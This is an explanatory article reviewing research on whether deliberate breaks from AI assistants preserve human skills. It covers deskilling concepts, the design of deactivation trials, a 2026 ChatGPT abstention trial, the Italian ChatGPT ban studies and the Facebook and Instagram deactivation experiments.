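# Can Deliberate Breaks from AI Tools Preserve Human Skills and Judgment?

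## What a break from AI is meant to do, and how breaks are tested

A break from AI is a set period during which a person or organization deliberately does without AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions, draft text and write code on request. Researchers call this abstention. Some people choose to abstain, and some employers require it. In experiments, researchers pay people to abstain or block the software on their computers. The usual hope is that occasional practice without AI will preserve abilities that weaken under constant help. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, cites a survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

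It is not yet known how long or how frequent breaks from AI must be to preserve a skill. An analyst who uses an assistant every working day to write reports could put it away for one day a week (about fifty days a year), or for two weeks each summer (ten working days, followed by fifty weeks of ordinary use). It is unclear whether either schedule would preserve her ability to write reports without the assistant. Yuichi Mori, a physician-researcher at the University of Oslo, told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now."

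### Deskilling and related terms

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. A driver who once knew her city's streets may no longer be able to cross town without satellite navigation after following it for ten years. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire an ability because a tool did the work during learning. A student whose AI assistant writes every program in an introductory course can pass without learning to write one. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* traces the pair of terms to the physicians Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol. Never-skilling is probably harder to detect, as Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training, because a skill that never formed leaves no decline for examiners to notice. They add that there is still no direct evidence of never-skilling among clinical trainees.

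Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool, such as using a shopping list instead of memory. In *When AI performs, what remains?*, a review of research on AI and human ability, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) accept that offloading is often sensible. They see the danger in offloading the practice through which people acquire a skill. A lawyer loses little by letting software number her clauses, but a trainee who lets it find the weak clause in every contract misses the work that would have taught him to find it.

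Overreliance is accepting a tool's output when one's own judgment, or a check, would have done better. For example, a traveler who finds a museum closed because an assistant gave the wrong opening hours has overrelied if the museum's website was easy to check. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains, the term describes what people do, not how much they trust the tool. It includes delegating a task that one should have kept as well as adopting a wrong answer. The opposite mistake is underreliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as rejecting correct advice.

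These distinctions matter because a break would help with some of the problems and not others. Tsim and colleagues consider deskilling, the loss of a skill a person once had, straightforward to remedy in principle by bringing back the practice that the tool displaced. A beginner who never learned the skill has nothing to fall back on, so he may be stuck during a two-week break unless somebody teaches him. Overreliance is harder to address with a break, because judging whether an assistant's answer is right is a skill that people can practice only while the assistant is available.

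### Practice, diagnosis and habit

A break could do three jobs: give practice, reveal what a person has lost, or reset a habit.

Practice requires doing the task. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on expertise in medicine, describes clinicians losing chances for "repetition, correction, and consolidation" to automation, and time away from a tool doesn't supply these by itself. An analyst gets no practice if she spends her two AI-free weeks at the beach, or if she stays at work but saves the hard reports until the assistant comes back. Evidence from breaks from social media is not encouraging. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) tracked people's phones and found that about three-quarters of the time saved by giving up Facebook went to other apps, as did all of the time saved by giving up Instagram. In the main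 AI trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), some participants asked friends, relatives or colleagues for the help they would have sought from AI, which may provide company but does little to maintain the skill.

A break can also work as a test. Riva and colleagues ask whether an organization's teams would perform as well as they did before adoption if the assistant stopped working for a week. Lenharo describes a similar case, published in 2018 by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team. Accountants had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade, and when it was removed, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The removal revealed the loss of skill but did not repair it. In medicine, a much-cited Polish study of colonoscopy similarly compared doctors' results without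 AI before and after they had begun to use it. Riva and colleagues caution that poor performance on the first day may partly reflect low motivation or the disruption of changed conditions. Results can also be reassuring. They cite customer-support agents who kept part of their productivity gains when their AI assistant went down.

One purpose of a break is to reset a habit. Many people open an assistant before they have thought about the problem, and a period without it might break that reflex. Lower or more selective use once the tool is available again would be evidence that it had, while a return to the earlier level of use or above it would count as failure. After the 2018 Facebook trial described below, participants who had taken the long break went on using the service less than the others did. This is some evidence that a break can change a habit, but not that it restores any ability.

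A break from AI can achieve one of its aims but not another. An AI-free Friday could give an analyst regular practice but leave her just as likely to turn to AI automatically from Monday to Thursday. Two weeks without AI could break that habit in someone whose work during those weeks never called on the skill she was worried about.

### How a deactivation trial works

Comparing people who use a service with people who don't is a poor way to measure its effects, because the two groups differed to begin with. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own social media data, the estimates differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions. Deactivation trials avoid this problem by randomly assigning some existing users to stop, usually for pay, and comparing them with users who keep the service or stop only briefly. The 2018 Facebook trial reported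 in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) is a clear example.

The researchers first recruited participants through Facebook ads for a study of "internet browsing". The ads did not mention deactivation, so that they would not attract people who already wanted to quit. The researchers accepted users who reported spending between 15 minutes and 10 hours a day on Facebook.

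Next they asked each participant for the smallest payment they would accept to leave Facebook for four weeks. A computer had already drawn an offer. If the offer was higher than the participant's figure, the participant was paid the offer for staying off; if it was lower, there was no deal. Under this procedure, called the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, participants do best by answering honestly, because their figure affects whether they get a deal but not how much they are paid. Overstating it may lose them a deal they would have wanted, and understating it may commit them to one they dislike.

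The researchers also used these offers to randomize participants. About a third drew $102 and nearly all the rest drew $0. The researchers then compared only people who had asked for less than $102, which left 580 who were offered money to leave and 1,081 who were not. Both groups were willing to leave for $102, and chance alone decided who got the offer.

Everyone, including the control group, also had to leave Facebook for 24 hours. Later trials compared a short break with a longer one. The 2020 study of Facebook and Instagram compared one week with six, and the AI trial compared one day with fourteen. If every participant takes some break, they all believe they are in a study of breaks, so there is less risk that only one group gives the answers it thinks the researchers want, or that people quit when they learn which group they are in. However, this design measures only the effect of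 the extra time. The 2020 study estimates the effect of five more weeks, but not any effect that the first week had on both groups.

Researchers also measured compliance, the share of participants who stayed off. In 2018 a program checked the public profile pages of people in the paid group about four times a day and emailed anyone whose account had been reactivated. For the 2020 trial, Meta's records showed who had logged in. Zhao and colleagues blocked AI sites with a browser extension, which also read each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations and so could detect use on a phone.

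The last step is to measure the groups again after the break has ended, because a difference on the final day might vanish within a week of normal use. The lasting effect that matters for skills is one that researchers can still measure when the tool is available again. The 2018 team did this follow-up after about three and a half weeks, and Zhao and colleagues did it after two.

The AI trial measured loneliness, mood, social contact and time spent working, but not how well people wrote, reasoned or coded unaided. Such a test would be easy to add. Participants would take an unaided test before the break, another at the end and a third some weeks after they got the assistant back. The control group would take the same tests, so that any gain from familiarity with them would cancel out.

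### Compliance, dropout and who signs up

Some people assigned to a break will use the tool anyway. Comparing only those who complied would bias the result, because people who can stay off a tool for two weeks differ from people who cannot. An intention-to-treat comparison avoids this by keeping everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. It measures the effect of asking a population like this to take a break.

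Researchers estimate the effect of actually staying off by dividing the intention-to-treat difference by the difference in compliance. In the 2018 trial, the paid group's accounts were inactive on 90% of checks, compared with 2% for the control group, a difference of 0.88. A raw difference of 0.08 SD (a unit explained below) would become 0.08 ÷ 0.88, or about 0.09. The calculation assumes that assignment affects people only through the time they spend off the service. The adjusted figure is the main result in both Allcott trials.

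Dropout distorts results more when it differs between groups. Suppose a break had no effect, but the control members who left early were mostly lonely. The remaining control members would be less lonely than the break group, so the break would appear to have made people lonelier. If mostly contented control members had left, the break would appear to have reduced loneliness. In the 2018 trial, fewer than 2% of either group skipped the final survey, so this risk was small. In the AI trial, 85.9% of the two-week group finished, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group, plausibly because full compliance earned $80 in the two-week group and $5.71 in the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they gave extra weight to finishers who resembled the people who dropped out, but this method corrects only for traits the researchers recorded.

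Studies that pay people to take a break tend to leave out those who value the service most, because they are the most likely to refuse. Facebook showed the 2018 advertisement to 1.9 million people, and the final comparison included 1,661 of them. Of those who named a price, 39% wanted $102 or more, and the researchers left them out. In the 2020 study, fewer than one in a hundred invited users ended up in the sample. This may be a serious gap for research on AI, since Zhao and colleagues admitted only users willing to abstain for $40 a week. A programmer who would lose far more than that by working without AI would refuse, and her skills are among those that people worry about.

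### What a tenth of a standard deviation means

Trials use different questionnaires and tests, so researchers state effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's scores vary. On a test where the average is 100 and the SD is 15, an effect of 0.10 SD is 1.5 points.

If scores follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.10 SD moves an average person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile. Zhao and colleagues measured a fall in loneliness of roughly this size during the break. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who took the long break would be less lonely about 53% of the time. On a skill test, a fall of the same size would mean worse performance.

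For scale, Allcott and colleagues cite an analysis of 419 randomized trials in which psychological interventions improved well-being by 0.27 SD on average, which would move the average person to about the 61st percentile. An average effect of 0.10 SD might mean a slight change in everyone, or a change of a full SD in one person out of ten and none in the rest. A simple two-group comparison needs about 1,570 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 SD at the usual 5% threshold, but only about 175 for an effect of 0.30 SD. A small trial could therefore easily miss a modest loss or recovery of skill.

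### Maintenance, changed use or adaptation

People who agree that AI can erode skills disagree about what to do. Some see breaks as a way to maintain those skills. Cognitive World's *Deskilling Healthcare* (2025), an opinion piece, suggests regular refresher training in making clinical decisions without AI. The reasoning appears in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a set of guidelines that require people who perform ultrasound scans to be able to work safely when the tool is unavailable, unsuited to the case or wrong. The case for breaks depends largely on whether the human is supposed to catch the machine's errors, because someone who can no longer read a scan cannot tell when the software has misread it.

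Others would keep the AI and change how people use it. *Deskilling dilemma* states that the aim of countering deskilling is not to reject the technology. Zhao and colleagues, whose concern is social contact, consider complete abstention unlikely to be practical or desirable. Riva and colleagues propose that people who are still building a skill make a first attempt before the AI helps, and that organizations measure unassisted competence alongside assisted output. They present both as ideas to test. If people can practice during ordinary AI-assisted work, a separate break adds less benefit.

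A third view is that losing some skills is ordinary adaptation. Surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became standard never learned to do the same operations without it and do not need to, an example that Tsim and colleagues take from earlier work. Schools adapted to the calculator without the collapse in arithmetic that critics had predicted, as *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) recounts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) contrasts the limited field evidence of AI deskilling with a large contrary record from earlier technologies. The paper on clinical reasoning concedes that the calculator comparison has a weak point. Calculators took over arithmetic, while AI is moving into judgment and interpretation, which people would need to decide which skills they can safely lose.

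## Two weeks without AI assistants: a 2026 trial of ChatGPT users

Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues paid American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks. They wanted to know whether ordinary use of AI leaves people more isolated, so they measured loneliness and social contact, not skills. Their results are still relevant to skills because they indicate how well people stick to such a break and how much of their old use they resume afterwards.

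Earlier research on AI and social life focused on people who treat chatbots as companions, an uncommon use. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, while practical guidance, information and writing made up more than three-quarters. These everyday uses could help or harm social life. An assistant that helps someone finish a report early leaves her more time for friends, but it may also replace the colleague she would have asked for help.

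### Recruitment, payment and blocking

The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants had to have used ChatGPT as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month, and to browse mainly with Chrome. They also had to be willing to go without AI for $40 a week, and 2,895 said they were. The researchers invited 1,250 people to a first survey, and 625 entered the trial. They sorted these participants by how heavily and how long they had used ChatGPT, then randomly assigned 306 to 14 days without AI and 319 to one day, so that the two groups would match.

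The trial's payment of $40 a week, or about $170 a month, was generous by one standard. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 US users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a random sum between $1 and $500. They estimate that half of users would accept about $11. The average was much higher, at $124.50, because some people valued the tools highly, and 12% turned down even $500. However, the survey offers were hypothetical, and people who say they would quit for $11 might not do it. Regular users also wanted a median of about $37 more than infrequent ones, and people who used AI for work wanted $9 more. The trial therefore probably missed many of those who depend on AI most, although its 15-minute minimum also excluded casual users.

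The browser extension blocked 36 AI services for the assigned period, but only in Chrome. On phones and in other browsers, it could detect only ChatGPT use, so someone who used a different assistant on her phone would have appeared compliant unless she reported it in a survey.

Of the 263 people who finished the two-week break, 214 (81%) stayed off AI throughout, as far as the researchers could tell. A single message to ChatGPT counted as a violation. Among all 306 people assigned to two weeks, including dropouts, 70% were confirmed to have complied. In the one-day group, 92% of finishers complied. Participants were volunteers who could earn $80 for full compliance, so compliance would probably be lower in an unpaid break of the same length.

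### Loneliness, social contact and working time

Participants filled in full surveys before the break, halfway through and at the end, with two shorter ones in between. They also answered brief daily questionnaires about their mood, the number of people they had dealt with, and the hours they had spent socializing and working. The table shows the effect of two weeks without AI compared with one day.

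| Outcome | During the break | Two weeks after it |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.10 SD lower | 0.16 SD lower |
| Social support | 0.10 SD higher | not measured |
| Number of people seen in person | 0.18 SD higher | not measured |
| Feeling of competence | no significant difference | 0.18 SD higher |
| Feeling of autonomy | no significant difference | 0.18 SD higher |
| Mood | no significant difference | no significant difference |
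| General well-being | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Working time | no significant difference | not measured |

The loneliness result is narrowly statistically significant. If the longer break had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time (p = 0.028). Zhao and colleagues planned two tests, one for loneliness and one for mood, and did not adjust for running both. The simplest adjustment doubles the p-value to 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. They also chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times the 0.10 SD they found. When a study is too small to detect an effect reliably, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too high, so the true effect may be below 0.10 SD.

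The researchers also departed from their registered plan to compare the first survey with the last, and instead based the published estimate on all five surveys. This probably matters little, because the planned type of comparison, weighted to correct for dropout, gave results of similar size.

Dropout is a larger worry, because more people left the one-day group. If that group had kept people as well as the two-week group did, it would have had about 12 more finishers for every hundred people assigned, and they would have made up one in seven of its finishers. By a rough calculation that assumes the other dropouts were alike in both groups, these missing people would have to be about 0.7 SD less lonely than the controls who stayed to explain the whole 0.10 SD difference. A gap that wide is unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the result.

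Participants worked about the same hours without AI. The difference was 0.05 SD, well within what chance would produce. The paper does not report how much they got done in those hours, so the break may still have reduced their output.

### Asking people instead of the assistant

Zhao and colleagues propose that assistants displace small exchanges between people. Someone who gets a recipe from ChatGPT has no reason to phone her father for it, and someone who tests an idea on ChatGPT may not take it to a colleague. Asking a father or a colleague for this kind of help is not mainly social, but it can lead to conversation. If the account is right, a break should bring these exchanges back.

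Some of the evidence is consistent with people gradually finding substitutes for the assistant. The gaps between the groups in the number of daily interactions and in time spent socializing both widened over the two weeks. At the end, the two-week group described in their own words how their social lives had changed, and the researchers used software to sort the answers by theme. About 42% reported better social interactions, another 42% reported little or no change, and 9% reported worse or mixed ones.

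However, only 7.7% of the answers explicitly mentioned turning to people for help or company that the respondent would otherwise have sought from AI. That is about 20 people if everyone who finished answered. A larger share (18.8%) described seeking more interaction in general. Others credited more free time or less time on their devices (9.2%), or being more present in conversation (8.5%). Giving up almost any app could reduce screen time, so a good part of the effect may have little to do with AI in particular.

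The researchers also checked whether social life in the first week predicted loneliness at the end. Part of the break's effect on loneliness appeared to come from changes in time spent socializing (0.03 SD) and satisfaction with social contact (0.05 SD). These estimates are weak evidence of cause because the researchers randomly assigned people to take a break, but not to see friends. People who socialized more in the first week may have been growing less lonely for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

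They also found that loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the drop was unrelated to how much time people spent on AI each day. The second finding doesn't fit the simplest displacement account, in which the heaviest users lose the most conversation and so should gain the most from a break. They suggest that an assistant becomes part of a person's routines over months or years, regardless of how much time the person spends on it each day. People who signed up early may also differ from later users in ways that affect how they respond to a break.

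Separate evidence suggests that contact with people reduces loneliness more than contact with a chatbot. 404 Media reported an experiment at the University of British Columbia with 300 first-semester students. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day for two weeks became about 9% less lonely. Those who messaged a chatbot daily became about 2% less lonely, the same as students who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. This supports the last step of Zhao and colleagues' account, that more human contact reduces loneliness. It does not show that people who lose an assistant will seek that contact, or that asking a coworker about a spreadsheet helps as much as texting a fellow student every day.

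### After the assistants came back

Two weeks after the break, with AI available again, 442 participants answered another survey, including 76% of the people originally assigned to the two-week group and 66% of those assigned to one day. The two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 SD. This follow-up covered fewer people and used a different statistical model, so the increase from the earlier estimate does not show that the effect had grown. The survey did not repeat the questions about social contact, so it is unclear whether people were still seeing more of each other or were less lonely for some other reason.

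The evidence on habits is mixed. In the survey, the two-week group reported spending 0.43 SD less time on AI than the one-day group and using it 0.28 SD less intensively. ChatGPT usage data did not confirm this. Among the 326 people who shared their data, the two-week group averaged 68 fewer minutes on ChatGPT over the two weeks than before the trial, or about five minutes less a day. The two groups' changes did not differ significantly in minutes, messages or sessions.

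Several explanations are possible. People who have just been paid to give something up may believe, or want to report, that they now use it less. Only about half of those originally assigned shared their data, and individual use varied so much that a real reduction could have been missed. The survey asked about AI use, but the data covered only ChatGPT, so people could have cut down on other assistants, although ChatGPT was everyone's main one. In the 2018 Facebook trial, people who had taken the longer break did use the service less afterwards, but the only evidence of a similar change in the AI trial is self-reported.

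The result closest to skill is a rise in feelings of competence, which is not the same as a measured gain in ability. Participants rated how capable and how free to choose they felt on a standard questionnaire about psychological needs. Both scores were 0.18 SD higher in the two-week group at the follow-up, though neither had differed significantly at the end of the break. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such effects may take longer to develop.

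Participants may have felt more competent after the break because they had relearned how to do things for themselves, or because they were proud of having managed a difficult two weeks. They answered after getting their assistants back, so some may have been thinking of how capable they feel when using them. If unaided practice had rebuilt their abilities, one might also have expected them to feel more capable during the break. The trial did not test their unaided skills, so it cannot separate these explanations.

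Zhao and colleagues used the break as a research method and do not recommend that people give up AI. They would prefer assistants that encourage people to work with each other. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, helped fund the payments to participants through a grant program for mental health research. The researchers state that they chose to study ChatGPT before receiving the money and that the company had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish.

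### Ten diaries from South Korea

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), at the South Korean university KAIST, looked more closely at what happens to work during a break. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, they asked 11 heavy users of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to stop for four consecutive working days. They excluded one who did not follow the rules. The remaining ten were six students, a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English instructor. All had used the tools at least six times a day. Abstention was voluntary, but anyone who struggled could install software to block the services.

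Whenever participants felt the urge to use an assistant, they wrote the prompt they had wanted to enter in an online diary. They also rated the task's difficulty and their stress, and explained how they would manage without it. The researchers collected 200 entries and then interviewed each participant for about an hour.

Some participants responded to the break in ways that gave them little practice. One computer science student said she had put work off until after the study. Another student gave up tasks she would usually have handed to the assistant, such as organizing information. Others did the work to a lower standard, like the student who stopped polishing her English in messages to her professor. People also underestimated how long tasks would take. The English instructor became nervous when she saw how slowly she was finding materials, and had to rearrange her schedule or work late.

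Participants also found benefits in working alone. Several said that work they had done with AI did not feel like their own, and that they felt more ownership of tasks they finished by themselves. They understood their material better because they had to build the argument themselves. Having time for fewer tasks also made some of them think about which skills mattered in their profession. The computer science student decided that coding was not one of them, since she was a researcher and expected to always have help with it. In her case, the break led her to accept the loss of a skill, or to stop trying to acquire it.

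The diaries suggest that participants were reluctant to ask other people for help. They thought others would find their questions tiresome, and one feared being called a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone too lazy to search for an answer. Some did eventually ask people, and two of them found the answers more useful than the assistant's. Another participant thought people would have started talking to each other more if the break had lasted a year. That guess is consistent with the American trial, where the gap in social contact widened over two weeks.

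All ten said that using the tools had held back their skills. The junior developer said he could not catch a bug, which he blamed on copying code back and forth without understanding it. A student who had only ever done coding assignments with ChatGPT said she had little wish to learn and would not have joined the study if an assignment had been due that week. Voluntary breaks can therefore miss the people and tasks most dependent on the tools.

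Unlike their participants, Oh and colleagues argue that the gaps in people's work reflect how work has reorganized around instant help, and should not count as individual shortcomings or skill degradation. The study cannot settle which view is right. Interviewers asked about skills that people had rediscovered or relearned, but the published findings describe no recovered skill, and the study did not test anyone's skills.

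Participants felt strong pressure to go back to AI. One engineering student had once seen AI use as cheating but now thought that people who abstained only harmed themselves. Another said that even his professor told him to use an AI model to get paperwork over with. Someone who takes a break alone in a workplace where everyone else uses AI has to accept being slower than colleagues.

Ten diaries are enough to establish that these things happen and to suggest ideas for larger studies, but they are weak evidence of how common any of it is. Even in a random sample of ten, a problem reported by one person could affect anywhere from under 1% to about 45% of users, and this sample was not random, because the researchers chose frequent users who scored as dependent on the tools. The study had no follow-up. It also had no comparison group, so the benefits people described might have come from the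 novelty of the study or from spending an hour discussing their work with an interviewer. Oh and colleagues suggest that a break of more than a month, or one in another country, might give different results.

### Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT

Both of these studies depended on volunteers, whereas Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT applied to everyone in the country. Italy's data protection authority ordered the halt on March 31 over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users there until April 28. Two teams of economists and management researchers have used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code.

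Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban, the four weeks of the ban and four weeks after it. They compared the change in Italy with the change over the same weeks in France and Portugal, where ChatGPT remained available. This method, called difference-in-differences, measures the effect of the ban if all three countries would otherwise have followed the same trend. Their trends did not diverge significantly in the weeks before the ban.

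During the ban, Italian developers' output, measured by new projects, code updates and proposed changes to shared code, fell by 6.4%. They also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, though that result is only weakly significant. Both measures returned to about their earlier levels when ChatGPT came back. Output fell by 15.2% among the least experienced quarter of developers, judged by account age, but did not change significantly among more experienced developers. Bonabi and colleagues write that the novices had not fully recovered four weeks later, but the remaining shortfall was not statistically significant.

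After four weeks of coding without ChatGPT, developers' output was not above its earlier level, as it might have been if the break had strengthened their abilities. But this is a poor test of the idea. ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so few developers could have lost much skill to it. Public activity on GitHub also depends on free time and motivation, not only ability. The paper's measure of skill acquisition counts the languages a developer used for the first time, and a developer can use a new language by having ChatGPT write it. The decline during the ban shows that people did less without the tool, but not how much they had learned with it.

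Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the same ban and reached a different result for beginners. They compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before and after the ban began. Less experienced Italian developers became more productive without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce anything on a given day during the first two working days, with a smaller increase after that, and project owners accepted a larger share of the code they proposed. Experienced developers were slightly less productive on routine work such as fixing bugs. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to faulty answers they could not easily detect.

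Bonabi and colleagues' explanation for the conflict, that four days are too short to show the effect of losing a tool, is not enough. Their own estimate for the first week of the ban, which includes the same four working days, already shows output down by about 8% across all developers. The two teams also measured different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a developer did anything at all on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each developer did in a week. A beginner could have been active on more days and still produced less in total. The teams also used different comparison countries.

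Kreitmeir and Raschky state that Italians could still use the chatbots Claude and Bard during the ban, while Bonabi and colleagues write that neither had yet launched in Europe. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found signs that Italians got around the ban with software that hides a user's location. Such evasion would make the measured effect of the ban smaller than the effect of actually going without ChatGPT.

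### A study that tests thinking

The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* does measure thinking. Lead researcher Junho Park and his team change each participant's access to AI over about two weeks. Participants begin with their normal use. Software then blocks AI, first with an override and later without one, before participants return to normal use.

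Participants answer a few questions three times a day and visit the laboratory five times, including once at the start. At each visit they spend 60 to 75 minutes on thinking tasks while sensors record brain activity, heart activity, breathing and pupil size. The team wants to learn how changes in access affect thinking, productivity, stress, fatigue and daily habits.

In the phase with the optional block, a person who overrides it every few minutes probably needs the tool or has a strong habit, while someone who rarely overrides it may have been opening the assistant without much reason. Comparing this phase with the full block would help show whether an optional block is enough to change behavior, which matters to employers who might prefer one to a ban.

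The trial fits four phases into two weeks, so each lasts only a few days, which is little time for an ability to weaken or recover. The public description lists no comparison group, and all participants appear to go through the phases in the same order, so familiarity with the tests could raise scores across the five visits even if access to AI made no difference. The study has stopped recruiting, and no results had appeared by early December 2026.

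## Leaving Facebook and Instagram: knowledge, polarization and mood

Researchers had been paying people to leave social media for several years before Zhao and colleagues paid people to leave AI. The AI trial copied the main features of those experiments, including the short break for the control group. Unlike in the AI trial, researchers in the social media trials also quizzed participants on the news, asked them whether false stories were true, and recorded how they felt about political opponents and other ethnic groups. These are the only large trials of a break from a digital service that measured what people know and how they judge political claims, though none of these measures is a test of skill.

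### Four weeks without Facebook in 2018

In their first experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid one group $102 each to stay off Facebook for the four weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2018, while the control group stayed off for only 24 hours.

Staying off Facebook freed about an hour a day for the average participant. People reported spending less time online in general, watching more television alone, and seeing more of their family and friends.

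The group that had left Facebook also scored 0.19 SD lower than the control group on a quiz about recent events, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 42nd percentile.

Political polarization fell too. Issue polarization, or how closely people's opinions on matters such as immigration follow their party's line, fell by 0.10 SD. Affective polarization, or how much more warmly people feel toward their own side than toward the other, fell by 0.06 SD, a difference small enough to be chance. An index combining these with other measures fell by 0.16 SD. These declines do not show that people's judgment improved, because polarization measures how far apart the two sides are, not how well founded their opinions are. People who see less political news may hold their views less firmly.

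Well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations on a combined index. The clearest lasting effect was on Facebook use. Several weeks after the payments ended, people who had taken the long break reported spending over a fifth less time on the Facebook mobile app than the control group. They also wanted less money to give it up again. Economists often estimate the value of a free service by asking how much people would want to be paid to give it up. Allcott and colleagues concluded that such estimates may be too high, perhaps because longtime daily users overestimate how much they would miss Facebook.

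### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram in 2020

In 2020 a larger team led by two of the same economists ran a similar experiment with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta covered the costs but did not pay the academics. They had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Nine of the academics declared other financial ties to the company.

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the political results of an experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers randomly chose 27% of each group and paid them $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the presidential election. They paid the rest, the control group, $25 to stay away for the first of those weeks. Meta deactivated the accounts, but people could log back in if they gave up the payment. Everyone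 could keep using Messenger and WhatsApp. After the control group returned, 15% to 20% of the six-week group used the service on a typical day, compared with about 90% before the experiment.

Leaving Facebook barely changed overall political knowledge. The score fell by 0.033 SD, which could be due to chance, but it combined two changes in opposite directions.

Leaving Facebook reduced people's knowledge of the news. When asked to tell real recent events from plausible ones that had never happened, people who had left scored 0.098 SD lower than the control group. They were less likely to know that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan, or that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. They were more likely to believe, wrongly, that Donald Trump had announced an end to his public rallies. In the control group, college graduates scored 0.54 SD higher than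 people without a degree, so the loss was a little under a fifth of that gap.

The second change was a possible gain in resisting misinformation. Participants also had to tell true statements from false ones circulating about topics such as COVID-19 and the ballots, and people who had left Facebook did 0.042 SD better. They were less likely to believe that people had cast millions of fraudulent ballots, for example, while their belief in the true statements did not change. This result is weaker than the first because, although significant on its own (p = 0.012), it was not significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

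People who left Facebook got less news partly because they did not replace what they had seen there. Control participants whose phones the researchers tracked spent about 43 minutes a day on the Facebook app. The long-break group spent only about one extra minute a day on news apps, and about ten more on Instagram and other social apps. They also reported getting less political information from television and online news outlets. Facebook had probably been showing them those outlets' stories, and they did not seek them out elsewhere.

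Leaving Facebook also reduced political participation by 0.167 SD on an index of six activities, and leaving Instagram reduced it by 0.090 SD. Most of the decline was in things people do online, such as posting about politics and signing petitions. People who left were just as likely to vote, and the researchers could rule out a change in turnout of more than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Trump, but the effect narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

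According to Meta's records, people who had left for six weeks also used the platforms less after the paid break ended. From then until late December, almost two months later, they spent 23% less time on Facebook than the control group and 15% less on Instagram. These figures support the 2018 result, which was self-reported.

### Why the two experiments differ on polarization

In 2020 the researchers found no significant change in polarization. Their estimates for issue polarization were precise enough to rule out an effect larger than 0.04 SD in either direction, whereas the 2018 experiment had found a fall of 0.10 SD.

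Allcott and colleagues offer two explanations. During a presidential election, people hear about politics from many sources, including television and conversation, so giving up one source changes little, whereas a midterm election gets less attention. The two surveys also asked about different issues, and leaving Facebook may have affected opinions on some more than others.

Chance may also explain part of the difference between the 2018 and 2020 results. The 2018 comparison had 1,661 people, less than a tenth as many as the Facebook part of the 2020 study, so its estimates were much less precise. The two estimates for affective polarization are compatible. It fell by 0.06 SD in 2018 and 0.031 SD in 2020, and the plausible range for 2020, from no change to a fall of 0.062 SD, just includes the 2018 figure. Later results are closer to those from 2020. In a 2025 presentation of their own trial,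 described below, the political scientists Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues list a Facebook trial in France among several that left political attitudes unchanged.

An effect of 0.031 SD equals about a year and a half of growth in affective polarization in the United States, which has risen by about 0.021 SD a year since 1978. Even an effect this small could matter if it built up over the years, but a five-week difference between groups cannot show whether it would. There may also be ways to reduce polarization without asking anyone to leave the platforms. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed the order of posts in people's feeds for six months and report a small reduction in polarization with no loss of engagement.

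### Mood

Allcott and colleagues reported the 2020 study's effects on mood separately. They asked participants how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and combined the answers into one index. The index improved by 0.060 SD for people who left Facebook for six weeks and by 0.041 SD for people who left Instagram, compared with controls who left for one week.

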